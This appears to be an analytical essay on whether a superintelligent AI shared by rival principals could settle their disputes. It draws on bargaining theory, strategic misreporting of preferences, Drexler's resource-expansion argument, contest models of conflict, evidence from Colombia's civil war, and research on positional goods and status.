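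Sellers' messages expressed slightly less negative emotion after the AI mediator spoke than before, while human mediators had no significant effect. Yet someone walked away in 47 per cent of the disputes with an AI mediator, compared with 54 per cent without a mediator and 58 per cent with a human one. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

In one of the failed disputes with a human mediator, the two sides had nearly agreed. The buyer accepted the seller's offer of a full refund for returning the jersey, but refused to apologise. The seller then said they didn't negotiate with customers like this, and the buyer walked away. A better search for options wouldn't have helped much, because the two sides already had the main terms of a deal. A superintelligence might be far better than GPT-5 at persuading people to accept a deal, but that is a different ability from finding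 one.

### Where search stops

Once A has the gorge and B has the port, the division is on the Pareto frontier for these two issues. To gain one more point, A would need a twentieth of the port, and B would lose four points. The servant could examine every possible division of the gorge and the port without finding one that is better for both. When the principals have identical priorities, every division is on the frontier, so the servant cannot improve on any of them for both principals.

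The servant could keep adding terms that benefit both sides until the remaining conflict looks small. If GPT-4.1 could improve the sale of a domain with a few clauses about payment and transfer, a superintelligence might find additions worth $50,000 to each side, so that a $500 disagreement about the price would hardly matter. This is a good argument for the weak form of the claim, at least where such additions exist. But either side could still threaten to refuse the whole package unless it got the extra $500. The more valuable the package, the more the other side would lose by wrongly treating that threat as a bluff. Adding terms therefore gives both sides more to lose if the deal fails, but it doesn't decide who gets the $500.

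### Whether principals would reveal their interests

The discussion so far assumes that the servant knows what each principal wants. Hale and Gratch showed their mediators the preferences of both sides. Real principals might lie about their preferences, because a servant trying to be fair will give more to whoever seems to be giving up more.

*The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) analyses a method that mediators have used in divorces. Each side reports how it divides its points among the issues, and each issue goes to whoever put more points on it. The side that is ahead then hands over parts of what it won, starting where the two reports are proportionally closest, until both have the same number of reported points. If both sides report honestly, the result is on the Pareto frontier and neither side would prefer the other's share.

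Suppose A's true weights are 80 for the gorge and 20 for the port, and B's are the reverse. If both report honestly, each gets 80 points. But suppose A knows B's weights and reports 21 for the gorge and 79 for the port. A still wins the gorge, because B put only 20 on it. A also now appears to be far behind, so B has to give A more than a third of the port.

| Reports | A's true points | B's true points |
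|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 80 | 80 |
| A reports 21 and 79, and B is honest | 87 | 50 |
| A reports 21 and 79, and B reports 79 and 21 | 20 | 20 |

Each side would prefer to lie while the other is honest, because if both lie in this way, each gets the issue it cares less about and both do worse than if they had split every issue in half. Lying is also risky for a principal that is wrong about the other's weights. If B's true weights were 30 and 70, honesty would get A about 73 points, while the same lie would get it about 13. Aziz and colleagues show that, with a suitable rule for ties, the method always has stable outcomes in which neither side can gain by changing its report. The combined points in those outcomes are at least three quarters of what honesty would produce, so lying can change who gets the gains from trade without destroying most of them.

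A cleverer mediator can't always solve this problem. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) studies situations such as price-setting, in which each firm reports privately to a mediator and then receives a recommendation. No mediator can get the firms to share anything useful about their own costs, though one can sometimes get them to share useful information about demand for their products. Whenever sharing could raise the firms' combined profit, that profit still falls short of what a mediator who already knew everything could achieve, because the firms need a reason to report honestly. This limit comes from the firms' incentives, so it would also apply to a superintelligent mediator that had to rely on their reports. A shared servant might do better than the mediators in this model, because it could arrange payments between the principals and carry out the deal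 itself.

The servant could also learn from what principals do instead of what they say. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) considers a robot that watches several people work for themselves, infers what each wants, and then acts for all of them. People have a reason to act as if they like something more than they do, but they then do worse at their own work. If they care enough about the results of that work, compared with what the robot will do for them later, honest behaviour is the best strategy. In a vote among three options, giving the voters' own actions as much importance as the outcome reduced the share of preferences open to manipulation from a third to a ninth.

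This safeguard probably weakens as the servant becomes more capable. If the servant produces nearly everything, the principals' own work matters little to them, so they lose little by pretending. A superintelligence might detect the pretense, but the principals could order it not to spy on them.

Yang and Nyarko instead suggest waiting until the price is fixed to ask the parties what they need. A buyer who urgently needs a domain will hide the deadline while the price is open, because the seller could charge more. Once they have agreed on a price that can't change unless both consent, the buyer can safely mention the deadline, and the seller can say it wants a quick sale too. Yang and Nyarko cite a study of procurement auctions in which suppliers knew which project location the buyer preferred. Only 42 per cent of bidders recommended that location when asked before the auction, but 94 per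 cent of winners did afterwards.

This works less well for parties who will negotiate again. If B learns this year that A is desperate for electricity, it can demand more for its cooperation next year. Confidential interviews would help, but a servant that obeys both principals can keep A's secrets from B only if B has agreed never to order it to reveal them. Even then, the servant's proposals could reveal some of what A told it. If it suggests that B offer electricity quickly, B can guess that A needs it badly.

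A more promising method for routine disputes is to limit how many each party can call important. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) shows that, under such a limit, the harm from dishonesty becomes negligible when the same kind of decision comes up many times. Suppose two governments have a thousand disputes, and each is known to care strongly about roughly a fifth of them. The servant lets each government call 200 of them important. A government that uses a claim on a dispute it doesn't care about has one fewer for those it does, so it does best by being as truthful as the limit allows. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects a bound in the original paper but confirms that the fraction of lies approaches zero as the number of decisions grows.

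The result requires the disputes to be similar and independent, which is more plausible for fishing quotas than for a border province or the balance of military power. Governments have only a few disputes over territory or military power, and each one is different. A government may sincerely consider all of them vital, so the servant would have no reliable budget to hold it to.

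## Enlarging the stock of resources

Once A and B have traded everything worth trading, better search can't make them both better off, but a larger stock of resources can. Drexler made this argument in a 2018 talk and returned to it in a 2024 article. He argues that if the stock grew a thousandfold, the difference between holding half of it and holding nine tenths would be small compared with what both sides would gain from the growth.

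### A thousandfold expansion

Suppose A and B each hold half of a stock of one unit, and the stock then grows by a factor *k*. The table compares an equal split with a split in which A takes 90 per cent.

| Growth | Each side's holding after an equal split | A's holding if it takes 90% | B's holding if A takes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (*k* = 1) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 50 per cent (*k* = 1.5) | 0.75 | 1.35 | 0.15 |
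| Fivefold (*k* = 5) | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Thousandfold (*k* = 1,000) | 500 | 900 | 100 |

If resources grow by 50 per cent, both sides could gain, but if A takes 90 per cent of the total, B ends up with less than a third of what it started with. With the same split, B breaks even if resources grow fivefold and has 200 times its original holding if they grow a thousandfold. In the talk, Drexler imagines billionaires who keep their lead and build starships, while the poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. He expects a fight over resources in the South China Sea to look absurd in such a world.

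People rarely reason this way because economies have never grown so fast. Drexler puts global growth at about 3.5 per cent a year. At that rate a 50 per cent increase takes about 12 years and a thousandfold increase about 200, so no government has had a reason to plan for a thousandfold increase. He adds that information goods, which one person can use without depriving another, will probably make up more of what people want. But he notes that competition for resources is only one cause of conflict, and he thinks its effects on religion, ethnicity and grievance would persist even if the competition vanished.

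### Three ways to value a larger share

Whether 900 units are much better than 500 depends on how quickly extra resources lose their value. Economists describe this with a utility function, which assigns a number to each amount *x* that someone might hold. Three simple functions give very different results:

- Under linear utility, *x*, each unit is worth as much as the last.
- Under logarithmic utility, ln *x*, each doubling is worth as much as the last.
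- Under the function −1/*x*, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, and utility never rises above zero.

If A's share of the enlarged stock rises from 50 to 90 per cent, A's resources rise from 0.5*k* to 0.9*k*. With linear utility, this increase is worth 0.4*k*. With logarithmic utility, it is worth ln(0.9*k*) − ln(0.5*k*), which equals ln 1.8, or about 0.59, for every *k*. With −1/*x*, it is worth about 0.89/*k*. The last two columns below compare the value of this increase with what A gains from the growth under an equal split.

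| Utility function | Value of having 90% instead of 50% | Relative to the gain from growth, *k* = 1.5 | Relative to the gain from growth, *k* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0.4*k* | 240% | 80% |
| ln *x* | 0.59 | 145% | 8.5% |
| −1/*x* | 0.89/*k* | 89% | 0.04% |

Drexler uses the logarithmic function, and the middle row supports him. Taking 90 per cent matters more to A than the growth does when *k* is 1.5, but only about a twelfth as much when *k* is 1,000. However, this comparison affects A's decision only if grabbing puts the growth at risk. If A will have at least 500 units either way, it is choosing between 500 and 900. That difference is worth 0.59 to A, the same as the difference between 0.5 and 0.9 before any growth. Growth that is not at risk therefore raises the motive to grab if utility is linear, leaves it unchanged if utility is logarithmic, and almost removes it if utility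 is −1/*x*.

Drexler acknowledges the problem in a footnote. Someone who receives $100,000 a year could be offered a rise to $200,000, or a choice between $100 million and $200 million. A logarithmic function gives the two doublings equal value, yet most people would care far more about the first. The function −1/*x* fits that preference better, since it makes the first doubling worth a thousand times the second. Drexler concludes more broadly that the value people place on an outcome depends on their situation when they judge it. His argument therefore requires the parties to judge the whole expansion from their starting position, in what amounts to a single decision.

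That requirement is hard to meet because people get used to being rich. After ten years on $100 million, the same person may want the second $100 million as much as they once wanted the second $100,000. Two governments that share a servant would therefore do best to agree on how to divide the resources before the growth starts, while 500 units still look like more than anyone could need. The agreement would still have to hold once 500 units seemed ordinary.

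### What a failed grab costs

Drexler also argues that someone who tries to take nearly everything provokes a conflict that a fair proposal would have avoided. Given this risk, he thinks the expected gain from grabbing is negative. Whether he is right depends on what A keeps if the attempt fails.

Suppose A can accept half of the enlarged stock for certain or try to take 90 per cent, with a probability *p* of success. Suppose also that a failed attempt stops the growth altogether, so that A keeps its original 0.5. With logarithmic utility, trying is worthwhile when

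*p* ln(0.9*k*) + (1 − *p*) ln 0.5 > ln(0.5*k*),

which simplifies to *p* > ln *k* / ln(1.8*k*). A would need a better than 41 per cent chance of success at *k* = 1.5, and a better than 92 per cent chance at *k* = 1,000. On these assumptions, the prospect of vast growth is a powerful deterrent.

If the growth happens anyway and a failed attempt leaves A with a tenth of the enlarged stock, the condition becomes *p* > ln 5 / ln 9, or about 73 per cent. This threshold doesn't depend on *k*, so A is no more cautious when the stock has grown a thousandfold than when it hasn't grown at all.

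| Utility function | Chance needed if failure stops the growth, *k* = 1.5 | The same, *k* = 1,000 | Chance needed if failure leaves a tenth, any *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 29% | 56% | 50% |
| ln *x* | 41% | 92% | 73% |
| −1/*x* | 53% | over 99.9% | 90% |

For −1/*x*, the odds that A requires stay at 90 per cent in the last column because growth reduces both the value of winning and the harm of losing to almost nothing, in the same proportion. A larger stock makes A more cautious only when failure would take away something that doesn't scale with the stock, such as the growth itself or the lives of its people.

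Drexler gives global destruction as an example of the harm a conflict could do. If a failed grab left A with a hundredth of what it has today, the threshold under logarithmic utility would be about 90 per cent at *k* = 1.5 and 95 per cent at *k* = 1,000. A would then be cautious mostly because the war would be so destructive, and growth would add only a little to that caution.

The right assumption for a shared servant depends on how the principals set it up. If the servant works only while both consent, a failed grab could well stop the growth. If it keeps producing for whoever ends up in command, the loser gets a smaller share of a larger stock. Drexler's argument is much stronger under the first arrangement, but someone has to keep that arrangement in place.

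Risk also gives principals a reason to agree early. Bostrom and colleagues note that nobody yet knows who will build advanced AI, and that most actors value extra wealth less the more they have. They conclude that nearly everyone would benefit, before the winner is known, from something like an insurance scheme that redistributes some of the winner's gains. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of A and B gets 90 per cent and which gets 10. With logarithmic utility, each would accept any guaranteed share above 30 per cent instead of the toss, and with a utility of −1/*x*, any share above 18 per cent. Both would therefore much prefer a guaranteed half. With linear utility, each would insist on at least 50 per cent, so insurance would be worth nothing to them.

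### Satiable and linear preferences

A principal with the utility function −1/*x* has a satiable preference, meaning that a limited amount of resources nearly fulfils it. Once the principal holds 500 units, no further amount can raise its utility by more than 0.002. With a linear preference, each additional unit raises utility by the same amount.

Bostrom and colleagues estimate how cheap it would become to meet some satiable preferences as the economy grows. Giving everyone alive $40,000 a year would take 5 per cent of world output if the economy were roughly 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings larger. After a thousandfold expansion, the same income would cost less than 0.4 per cent of output. They also imagine a state so rich that 0.1 per cent of its GDP would give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life. It might then matter little whether the state gave 0.1,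 1 or 10 per cent, as long as it gave something. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

But a principal can have both satiable and linear preferences. In Forethought's account, people spend first on personal wants that are quickly satisfied. As they get richer, they shift their spending towards whatever has the most slowly diminishing returns, and a sufficiently rich person would spend nearly everything on that.

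Forethought thinks many of these wants, which take vast resources to satisfy, might be selfish, though optimists hope they are altruistic. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, want ever more copies of themselves living in bliss, collect galaxies, or keep building shrines to themselves. Billionaires' giving today is weak evidence for this view. They hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income.

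Growth could revive a conflict between principals like these. Suppose, for example, that A gets ln *c* in utility from spending *c* units on ordinary needs and 0.01 from each unit it spends on monuments. Until A has 100 units, an extra unit is worth more when spent on ordinary needs, so A builds no monuments. Beyond 100 units, A spends everything extra on monuments.

| | *k* = 1.5 | *k* = 1,000 |
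|---|---|---|
| Value to A of having 90% instead of 50% | 0.59 | 4 |
| Chance of success A needs, if failure leaves it a tenth | 73% | 50% |

At modest levels of wealth, A behaves exactly like a principal with logarithmic utility. After a thousandfold expansion, the larger share is worth almost seven times as much to A, and it will try to take that share whenever its chance of success is better than even. Someone who observed A only before the expansion would have seen no sign of the monuments.

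The same change affects bargaining. Forethought notes that if such people made a deal now, they might get most of what they want from goods that satisfy them quickly, whereas once they are very rich their remaining wants are linear and much harder to meet. This again favours an early agreement. However, a principal that can foresee its later wants, perhaps because the servant has told it, will bargain for monuments from the start.

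How much abundance helps therefore depends on which combination of preferences the principals have. A satiable principal and a linear one can easily share a very large stock. Forethought gives the example of people with common-sense ideals, who would be content to fill the Milky Way with the society they want, and total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible and could take every other reachable galaxy. Each group would get a future close to the best it can imagine, even if one of them began as a small minority.

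Two linear principals have much less to gain from a deal, even if their aims sound alike. Forethought imagines Annie and Bob, who both think worship supremely important but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob want the same things for incompatible purposes, so each could probably strike a better bargain with Claudia than with the other. More galaxies would allow both Annie and Bob more worship, but every galaxy would still have to go to one god or the other.

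### A larger prize to fight over

Sceptics can go further and argue that a larger stock gives people more to fight for. Economists study this with models called contests. In the standard version, which Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, set out, two identical sides compete for a prize worth *R*. A spends *G*<sub>A</sub> on arms and B spends *G*<sub>B</sub>, and A's chance of winning is its share of all the arms. A's expected payoff is

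*R* × *G*<sub>A</sub> / (*G*<sub>A</sub> + *G*<sub>B</sub>) − *G*<sub>A</sub>.

Each side keeps adding arms until one more unit would raise its expected winnings by only one unit. When both reach that point, each has spent *R*/4. Together they have spent half the prize, and each expects a net payoff of *R*/4, compared with *R*/2 from an unarmed equal split. Laying down their arms doesn't work on its own, because if neither side had any, either could win the whole prize by acquiring the smallest quantity. They would need an agreement that something other than their own weapons could enforce.

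If the prize grows a thousandfold, spending on arms and each side's net payoff do too. Garfinkel and Skaperdas stress that the larger winnings outweigh the cost of the extra arms, so in this model A and B are much better off even though they fight more. The model includes only the cost of producing the arms, so any damage from using them would be an additional loss.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas assume that both sides have linear utility, but a principal with diminishing returns wouldn't necessarily arm less. Suppose arms determine each side's share of the prize instead of who wins all of it. A then receives a definite amount, its share minus its spending, and wants that amount to be as large as possible whether its utility is linear, logarithmic or −1/*x*. Each side still spends a quarter of the prize.

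The utility curve matters if arming uses up something other than resources. Suppose each unit of arms leads to deaths, and each side minds those deaths as much when it is rich as when it is poor. As the prize grows, arming then grows in proportion if utility is linear, stays the same if it is logarithmic, and shrinks if it is −1/*x*. A servant that could build and operate weapons without soldiers would prevent many of these deaths. Both sides would then again lose only resources by arming, and growth would no longer restrain either of them.

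The results also depend on how arms turn into success. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, objects that the standard model never allows peace, since it makes success depend on the ratio of the two sides' efforts. He compares it with a model in which success depends on the difference between them:

A's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e<sup>*s*(*G*<sub>B</sub> − *G*<sub>A</sub>)</sup>).

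Here *s* measures how much an advantage in arms helps. If neither side has arms, one unit now gives A only a slight edge, which may not be worth its cost. In Hirshleifer's example, where *s* is 0.04 and the prize is 100, neither side gains by arming. He thinks this version suits conflicts with refuges and poor information, where the losing side can usually keep something.

Hirshleifer's model allows peace, but growth in the prize can end it. The first unit of arms raises A's expected winnings by *sR*/4, so peace lasts only while the prize *R* is no more than 4/*s*. With *s* at 0.04, the limit is 100, and any larger prize gives both sides a reason to arm. If the prize grew from 100 by a factor of a thousand, *s* would have to fall a thousandfold to keep the peace, for instance through enormous improvements in defence. Drexler thinks secure defence is technologically possible even between parties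 with very unequal resources, though he leaves the details for elsewhere.

A contest can also end because one side wants the prize much more than the other. In Hirshleifer's model, when one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100, the first spends about 66 on arms, while the second spends nothing and settles for a share of about 7 per cent. A satiable principal facing a linear one might make the same choice after a large expansion. If it began with half the stock, 7 per cent of a thousandfold stock would be 140 times its original holding.

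So far, nobody has had to produce the prize. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also model two sides that must produce it. Each side divides its labour and land between useful work and arms, and then the two fight over their combined output. If the sides are identical, each puts half its resources into arms. Making both a thousand times more productive doesn't change that fraction, because there is more to win but arming also means giving up more output. So growth increases arming when it enlarges only the prize, but not when it equally raises what people could produce by working.

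No ordinary economy wastes half its resources on arms. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) explains that the costs of conflict vary widely with how well a society protects property, how capable its government is, and what its norms are, but still puts them well above the usual estimates of what taxes and trade barriers waste. Its definition of conflict includes lobbying and lawsuits, in which each side spends money to persuade a decision-maker. If A and B appointed a panel to divide the servant's output, the panel might prevent a war, but the more there was to divide, the more each side would be willing to spend arguing its case.

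### Oil and coffee in Colombia

Colombia's civil war provides evidence on both kinds of growth. In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Dube and Vargas (2013) distinguish two effects of a rise in income. The rapacity effect increases violence because there is more to seize. The opportunity cost effect reduces it because people with better wages give up more by joining an armed group. To separate the two, they followed more than 950 municipalities from 1988 to 2005 and compared places that depended on different exports as world prices changed.

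Oil fits the sceptics' argument. It employs few people but brings local governments a lot of revenue. When its price rose by 137 per cent between 1998 and 2005, paramilitary attacks in the average oil-producing municipality rose by an additional 14 per cent compared with places without oil. Kidnappings of politicians and other leaders also increased. In a 2008 draft of the paper, Dube and Vargas report that armed groups drilled into pipelines to steal oil, and that the mayors of six oil towns handed one paramilitary group control of more than half of their budgets.

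Coffee had the opposite effect. It needs many workers, so a fall in its price lowers wages. Between 1997 and 2003 the price fell by 68 per cent, and violence rose more in coffee-growing municipalities than elsewhere:

| Type of violence | Additional increase in coffee municipalities |
|---|---|
| Guerrilla attacks | 18% |
| Paramilitary attacks | 31% |
| Clashes | 22% |
| Deaths | 14% |

Wages and working hours also fell more in the coffee areas, which supports the explanation that fighting had become a relatively better job. Dube and Vargas found no extra coca planting there in satellite data, which counts against the possibility that farmers had brought in violence by switching to coca, the raw material of cocaine. Sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco followed the same pattern as coffee, while coal and gold followed that of oil.

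The coffee results give optimists a fair reply to the contest model, because they show that poverty, like wealth, breeds conflict. The oil results are also milder than the standard contest model would suggest. In that model, a prize 137 per cent larger draws 137 per cent more spending on arms, whereas paramilitary attacks rose by 14 per cent. The comparison is rough, since attacks aren't the same as spending and armed groups could seize only part of the oil money.

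Growth from a superintelligent servant may resemble a rise in oil prices more than a rise in coffee prices. Bostrom and colleagues expect superintelligence to replace most human labour and to send a larger share of income to the owners of capital. Wages would then fall while the stock of resources worth seizing grew, so both effects that Dube and Vargas identified would push towards violence. The coffee evidence applies less directly to the principals than to unrest among the people they govern, because a government with a superintelligent servant doesn't need to recruit poor farm workers.

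Sharing the new wealth widely could replace the missing wages, but it would give people an extra reason not to fight only if they would lose their share by fighting. In the model that Dube and Vargas use, workers join armed groups when fighting pays better than honest work. An income that people receive whether or not they fight adds the same amount to both choices, so it doesn't change which one pays better, although it may leave people less desperate. The risk of losing future gains also gives A more reason to accept half of the stock when a failed grab would stop the growth.

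## Rank, status and other positional goods

A servant could make commanders A and B a thousand times richer, but it couldn't put each of them ahead of the other. A positional good is one whose value to its holder depends on others having less of it or ranking lower. *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of the economist Hirsch's *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), argues that no amount of growth can satisfy the desire for distinction, exclusive access or leadership. As people get richer, these desires matter more to them, so extra output satisfies them less.

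Hirsch coined the term "positional good" but never defined it precisely. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs his meaning as scarce goods whose supply can be increased little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. This definition includes some goods that people would enjoy whatever their neighbours had, such as a stretch of seashore. The goods that depend on comparison are rank itself, being first, and things people value because few others have them.

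### Rank, rarity and being first

If the members of a group hold ranks from 1 to *n*, the ranks always add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which is 15 for a group of five. If the servant lifts one of five principals from fourth place to second, the others lose two places between them, however much wealth it also produces. *Priority and Position* quotes the philosophers Brighouse and Swift as saying that growth can't gradually improve the position of the worse off, because giving some people more of a positional good means giving others less.

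Ties can stop orders from clashing, though they leave the total unchanged if two principals who share first place each count as 1.5. If A and B each order the servant to put them ahead of the other, it logically can't obey both. But if each orders it only to keep the other from getting ahead, it can obey both by keeping them exactly level, for example with two dams of equal height on the river.

Tyssedal finds in Hirsch several reasons why some things are rare, and a servant could do much more about some of them than about others.

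| Why the supply is limited | Hirsch's examples | What a superintelligent servant could do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can make more | Old Master paintings, natural landscapes | Make perfect copies or new landscapes, if people accept them |
| Crowding spoils it | Suburbs, roads, "undiscovered" tourist destinations | Build more of them |
| People enjoy the scarcity itself | Status symbols | Very little, because extra supply destroys the value |

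In *What will be scarce?*, an essay that Fortune (2026) covered in April, the economist Imas describes experiments that isolate the last of these. He and Kristof Madarasz offered people a product and told some of them that a random subset of participants would be unable to get it. Those who were told this would pay roughly twice as much for the same product. Participants were anonymous, so they couldn't have been showing off.

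Nobody can later take away the rank of being first. If A's crew lands on Mars before B's, nothing the servant does afterwards will make B's crew the first. The servant could organise more races, such as to the moons of Jupiter, but both principals might care mainly about Mars. It could also land both crews at the same instant, which human engineers could hardly promise. That would satisfy two principals who each refuse to come second, but not one who wants to be first alone.

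### What stays scarce after automation

Imas expects cheap automated production to shift scarcity rather than end it. As people get richer, he argues, they spend more on things whose value depends on exclusivity or on who provides them. He calls this the relational sector, which he described on the Dwarkesh Podcast as goods and services where a human's involvement is part of the value. His opening example is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store.

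Some of his evidence suggests that a servant's products would make poor status symbols. He and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for art prints made with varying amounts of AI. Being the only copy rather than one of many raised the value of human-made work by 44 per cent, but of AI-generated work by only 21 per cent. People seemed to regard AI work as reproducible even when told there was only one copy.

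A reply under the essay, evidently by the economist Philip Trammell, points out that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers and the like since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer than then, yet the share of spending on human performers is still close to zero. He thinks this is because inventors kept producing new things to buy. If the same happens again, human-made luxuries may never dominate spending. But this helps the optimists only if people want the new things for their own sake, since a starship can be as much of a status symbol as a handmade suit. Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) also treats the desire for status as one that could outlast material abundance.

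### A model of relative wealth

A principal that cares about rank usually cares about other things too. Suppose A's wealth is *W*<sub>A</sub>, B's is *W*<sub>B</sub>, and A's utility is

ln *W*<sub>A</sub> + *b* ln(*W*<sub>A</sub> / *W*<sub>B</sub>).

The first term is the logarithmic utility that Drexler used for growth. The second is A's concern with its lead over B, and *b* measures how strong that concern is. B's utility has the same form with the letters swapped.

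If growth multiplies both fortunes by *k*, the first term rises by ln *k* for each principal, but the second term doesn't change, because *kW*<sub>A</sub> / *kW*<sub>B</sub> equals *W*<sub>A</sub> / *W*<sub>B</sub>. The two principals' second terms always add up to zero, since ln(*W*<sub>A</sub> / *W*<sub>B</sub>) is minus ln(*W*<sub>B</sub> / *W*<sub>A</sub>), so this part of the conflict is zero-sum.

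Equal growth is still a Pareto improvement for any value of *b*, but unequal growth may not be. If A's wealth grows by a factor *g* and B's by a factor *h*, A gains only when *g* is greater than *h*<sup>*b*/(1 + *b*)</sup>. With *b* at 1, A would turn down a plan that made it 30 times richer if the plan also made B a thousand times richer. So the servant has fewer plans to choose from than it would if neither principal cared about the other's wealth.

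The table shows this threshold for several values of *b*. It also covers the earlier choice between accepting half of a thousandfold stock and trying to take 90 per cent. If the attempt fails, the growth stops and each side keeps its original half.

| *b* | Growth A insists on if B's wealth grows 1,000-fold | Value to A of having 90% instead of 50%, relative to its gain from equal growth | Chance of success A needs before it will grab |
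|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 8.5% | 92% |
| 0.2 | 3-fold | 15% | 87% |
| 1 | 32-fold | 40% | 71% |
| 3 | 178-fold | 104% | 49% |

Drexler's argument mostly holds if *b* is 0.2. But if *b* is 3, A would rather have the larger share than become a thousand times richer, and it will risk the whole expansion at slightly worse than even odds.

As other wants are met, rank accounts for more of the conflict that remains. Suppose A values its own wealth *x* at −1/*x*, so that a limited amount nearly satisfies A, and *b* is 0.2. After total wealth grows a thousandfold, raising A's share from 50 to 90 per cent adds less than 0.001 through its own wealth and about 0.44 through its lead over B. A would then have almost no reason to want the larger share except to be ahead.

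### How much people care about position

Economists have tried to measure this concern by asking people to choose between imaginary worlds. In *Is more always better?* (1998) and *Are Positional Concerns Stronger in Some Domains than in Others?* (2005), Solnick and Hemenway offered one world in which the respondent has more than other people, and a second in which everybody has more than in the first but the respondent has less than others. In one question, the respondent could earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both worlds.

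A reader's comment on the blog Overcoming Bias gives figures that seem to come from the 2005 survey: 33 per cent chose to earn less and be ahead, and 48 per cent did when every amount was four times as large. In the model above, people choose to be ahead in both questions if their *b* is more than 0.5, so multiplying all the incomes by four should make no difference. The increase suggests that position matters more to people when they can imagine having plenty. However, the blog's *Mea Culpa*, a post that collects such results, quotes the 2005 survey as finding no significant effect of respondents' actual income.

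The answers depend heavily on the good. According to the same post, attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods in 1998, and vacation time was the least positional. People also gave more positional answers when choosing for their child. In 2005, health and safety were among the least positional goods. Respondents cared more about position for public goods than for private ones, which may matter for governments, since they mostly compare public goods. The differences are a matter of degree, though. *How much do we care about absolute versus relative income and consumption* found that relative standing matters somewhat even for vacations and insurance, and that the absolute level matters even for cars and houses.

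Later surveys mostly had similar results. Grolleau and Saïd (2008), in *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?*, repeated the survey in France with largely consistent results, and Carlsson and Qin cite a survey that found very small differences between Chinese and American students. Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, asked 1,552 people in Germany and let them say they had no preference. For income, 32.8 per cent preferred getting €3,000 a month when others got €2,000 over getting €4,000 when others got €6,000. The share who chose being ahead was 25.3 per cent for leisure and 16.4 per cent for debt. A child's IQ was the only item on which more people chose to be ahead than chose to have more. People who said they often compare themselves with others were more likely to choose being ahead on every item except debt, which suggests the questions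 measure roughly what they should.

Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2025), in *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?*, come closest to estimating *b*. They ran five experiments with 4,934 Americans in all, some about income and others about school grades or car safety. The income choices varied the respondent's income, the average income, and what others believed the respondent earned. On average, people would give up 0.164 per cent of their income to lower average income by 1 per cent. In the model, the ratio of these percentages, 0.164, equals *b*/(1 + *b*), so *b* is about 0.2. People would give up more, 0.259 per cent, to have others believe that their income was 1 per cent higher. Bottan and colleagues estimate that actually being richer than others is at most about a fifth as important to people as looking richer. Preferences varied widely, and some participants would have paid to make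 other people richer.

Rank also seems to matter for people's satisfaction with their lives. The Wellbeing Research Centre's *Income rank predicts wellbeing worldwide but social capital can buffer its effects* summarises a study of more than 90,000 people in 109 countries, in which wellbeing was more strongly correlated with income rank than with income itself. This correlation doesn't prove that raising someone's rank would make them happier.

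### From survey respondents to rulers

An average *b* of 0.2 would support the optimists, but it may be a poor guide to the people who would command a superintelligence. The respondents made hypothetical choices and compared themselves with an average of strangers, whereas a ruler may compare itself with one particular rival. People who reach the top of a government or a large company have usually spent decades competing for rank, so they may well care about it more than most, though the surveys provide no evidence on this.

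A government might also want to be ahead for reasons other than pride, such as safety from attack. A survey about salaries is weak evidence about that motive, which belongs with conflicts over power. But if a government acts for its citizens, and most of them would choose to have more even if others had more still, it has some reason to accept an unequal deal.

Asking the rulers might not help. When Bottan and colleagues asked people directly what they preferred, the average respondent claimed to prefer looking poorer. The preference for looking richer appeared only when respondents earned a bonus for predicting what most others would choose, which removes the embarrassment of seeming vain. A ruler who wants the dam for prestige could be just as reluctant to admit it to the servant.

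The surveys do show that people vary a great deal in how much they care about rank. Some of a shared servant's principals may hardly care about it, but a single one with a *b* of 3 is enough to threaten the arrangement.

### More hierarchies and larger audiences

One reply to the sceptics is that people can compete in many different hierarchies, each with its own first place. Marginal Revolution's *Polycentric Status Contests* reproduces the abstract of a paper by Vlad Tarko, who argues that markets tend to break up the worst status contests into competing hierarchies, while governments often prop up a single one. Willemyns makes a related point in *At least you’re likable*, replying to Imas that even if human attention becomes the scarce good, people will not necessarily all chase the same ranking.

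Adding hierarchies doesn't improve the average rank, since the ranks of *n* parties in each hierarchy still add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2. It helps only when the parties care about different hierarchies. If A puts 80 of its 100 points on having the strongest economy and 20 on having the most admired culture, and B does the reverse, each can lead in the one it values more, as in the trade over the gorge and the port. If both put 80 points on the economy, leading in culture does little to make up for having the weaker economy.

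The reply is a good one for ordinary people. A superintelligent servant could help someone find or found a chess club, a choir or a sport in which they would excel, and they needn't care who is richest. They can also avoid people who make them feel inferior. A commenter on Overcoming Bias already does this and finds it cheaper than buying a bigger house. Principals who share a servant can't avoid each other so easily, and they are likely to care about the same few things, such as wealth, territory and military strength. The problem is worse on Imas's own account of desire, which draws on René Girard's idea that people want things because others want them. On that account, if A starts to value a new hierarchy, B will soon want to lead it too.

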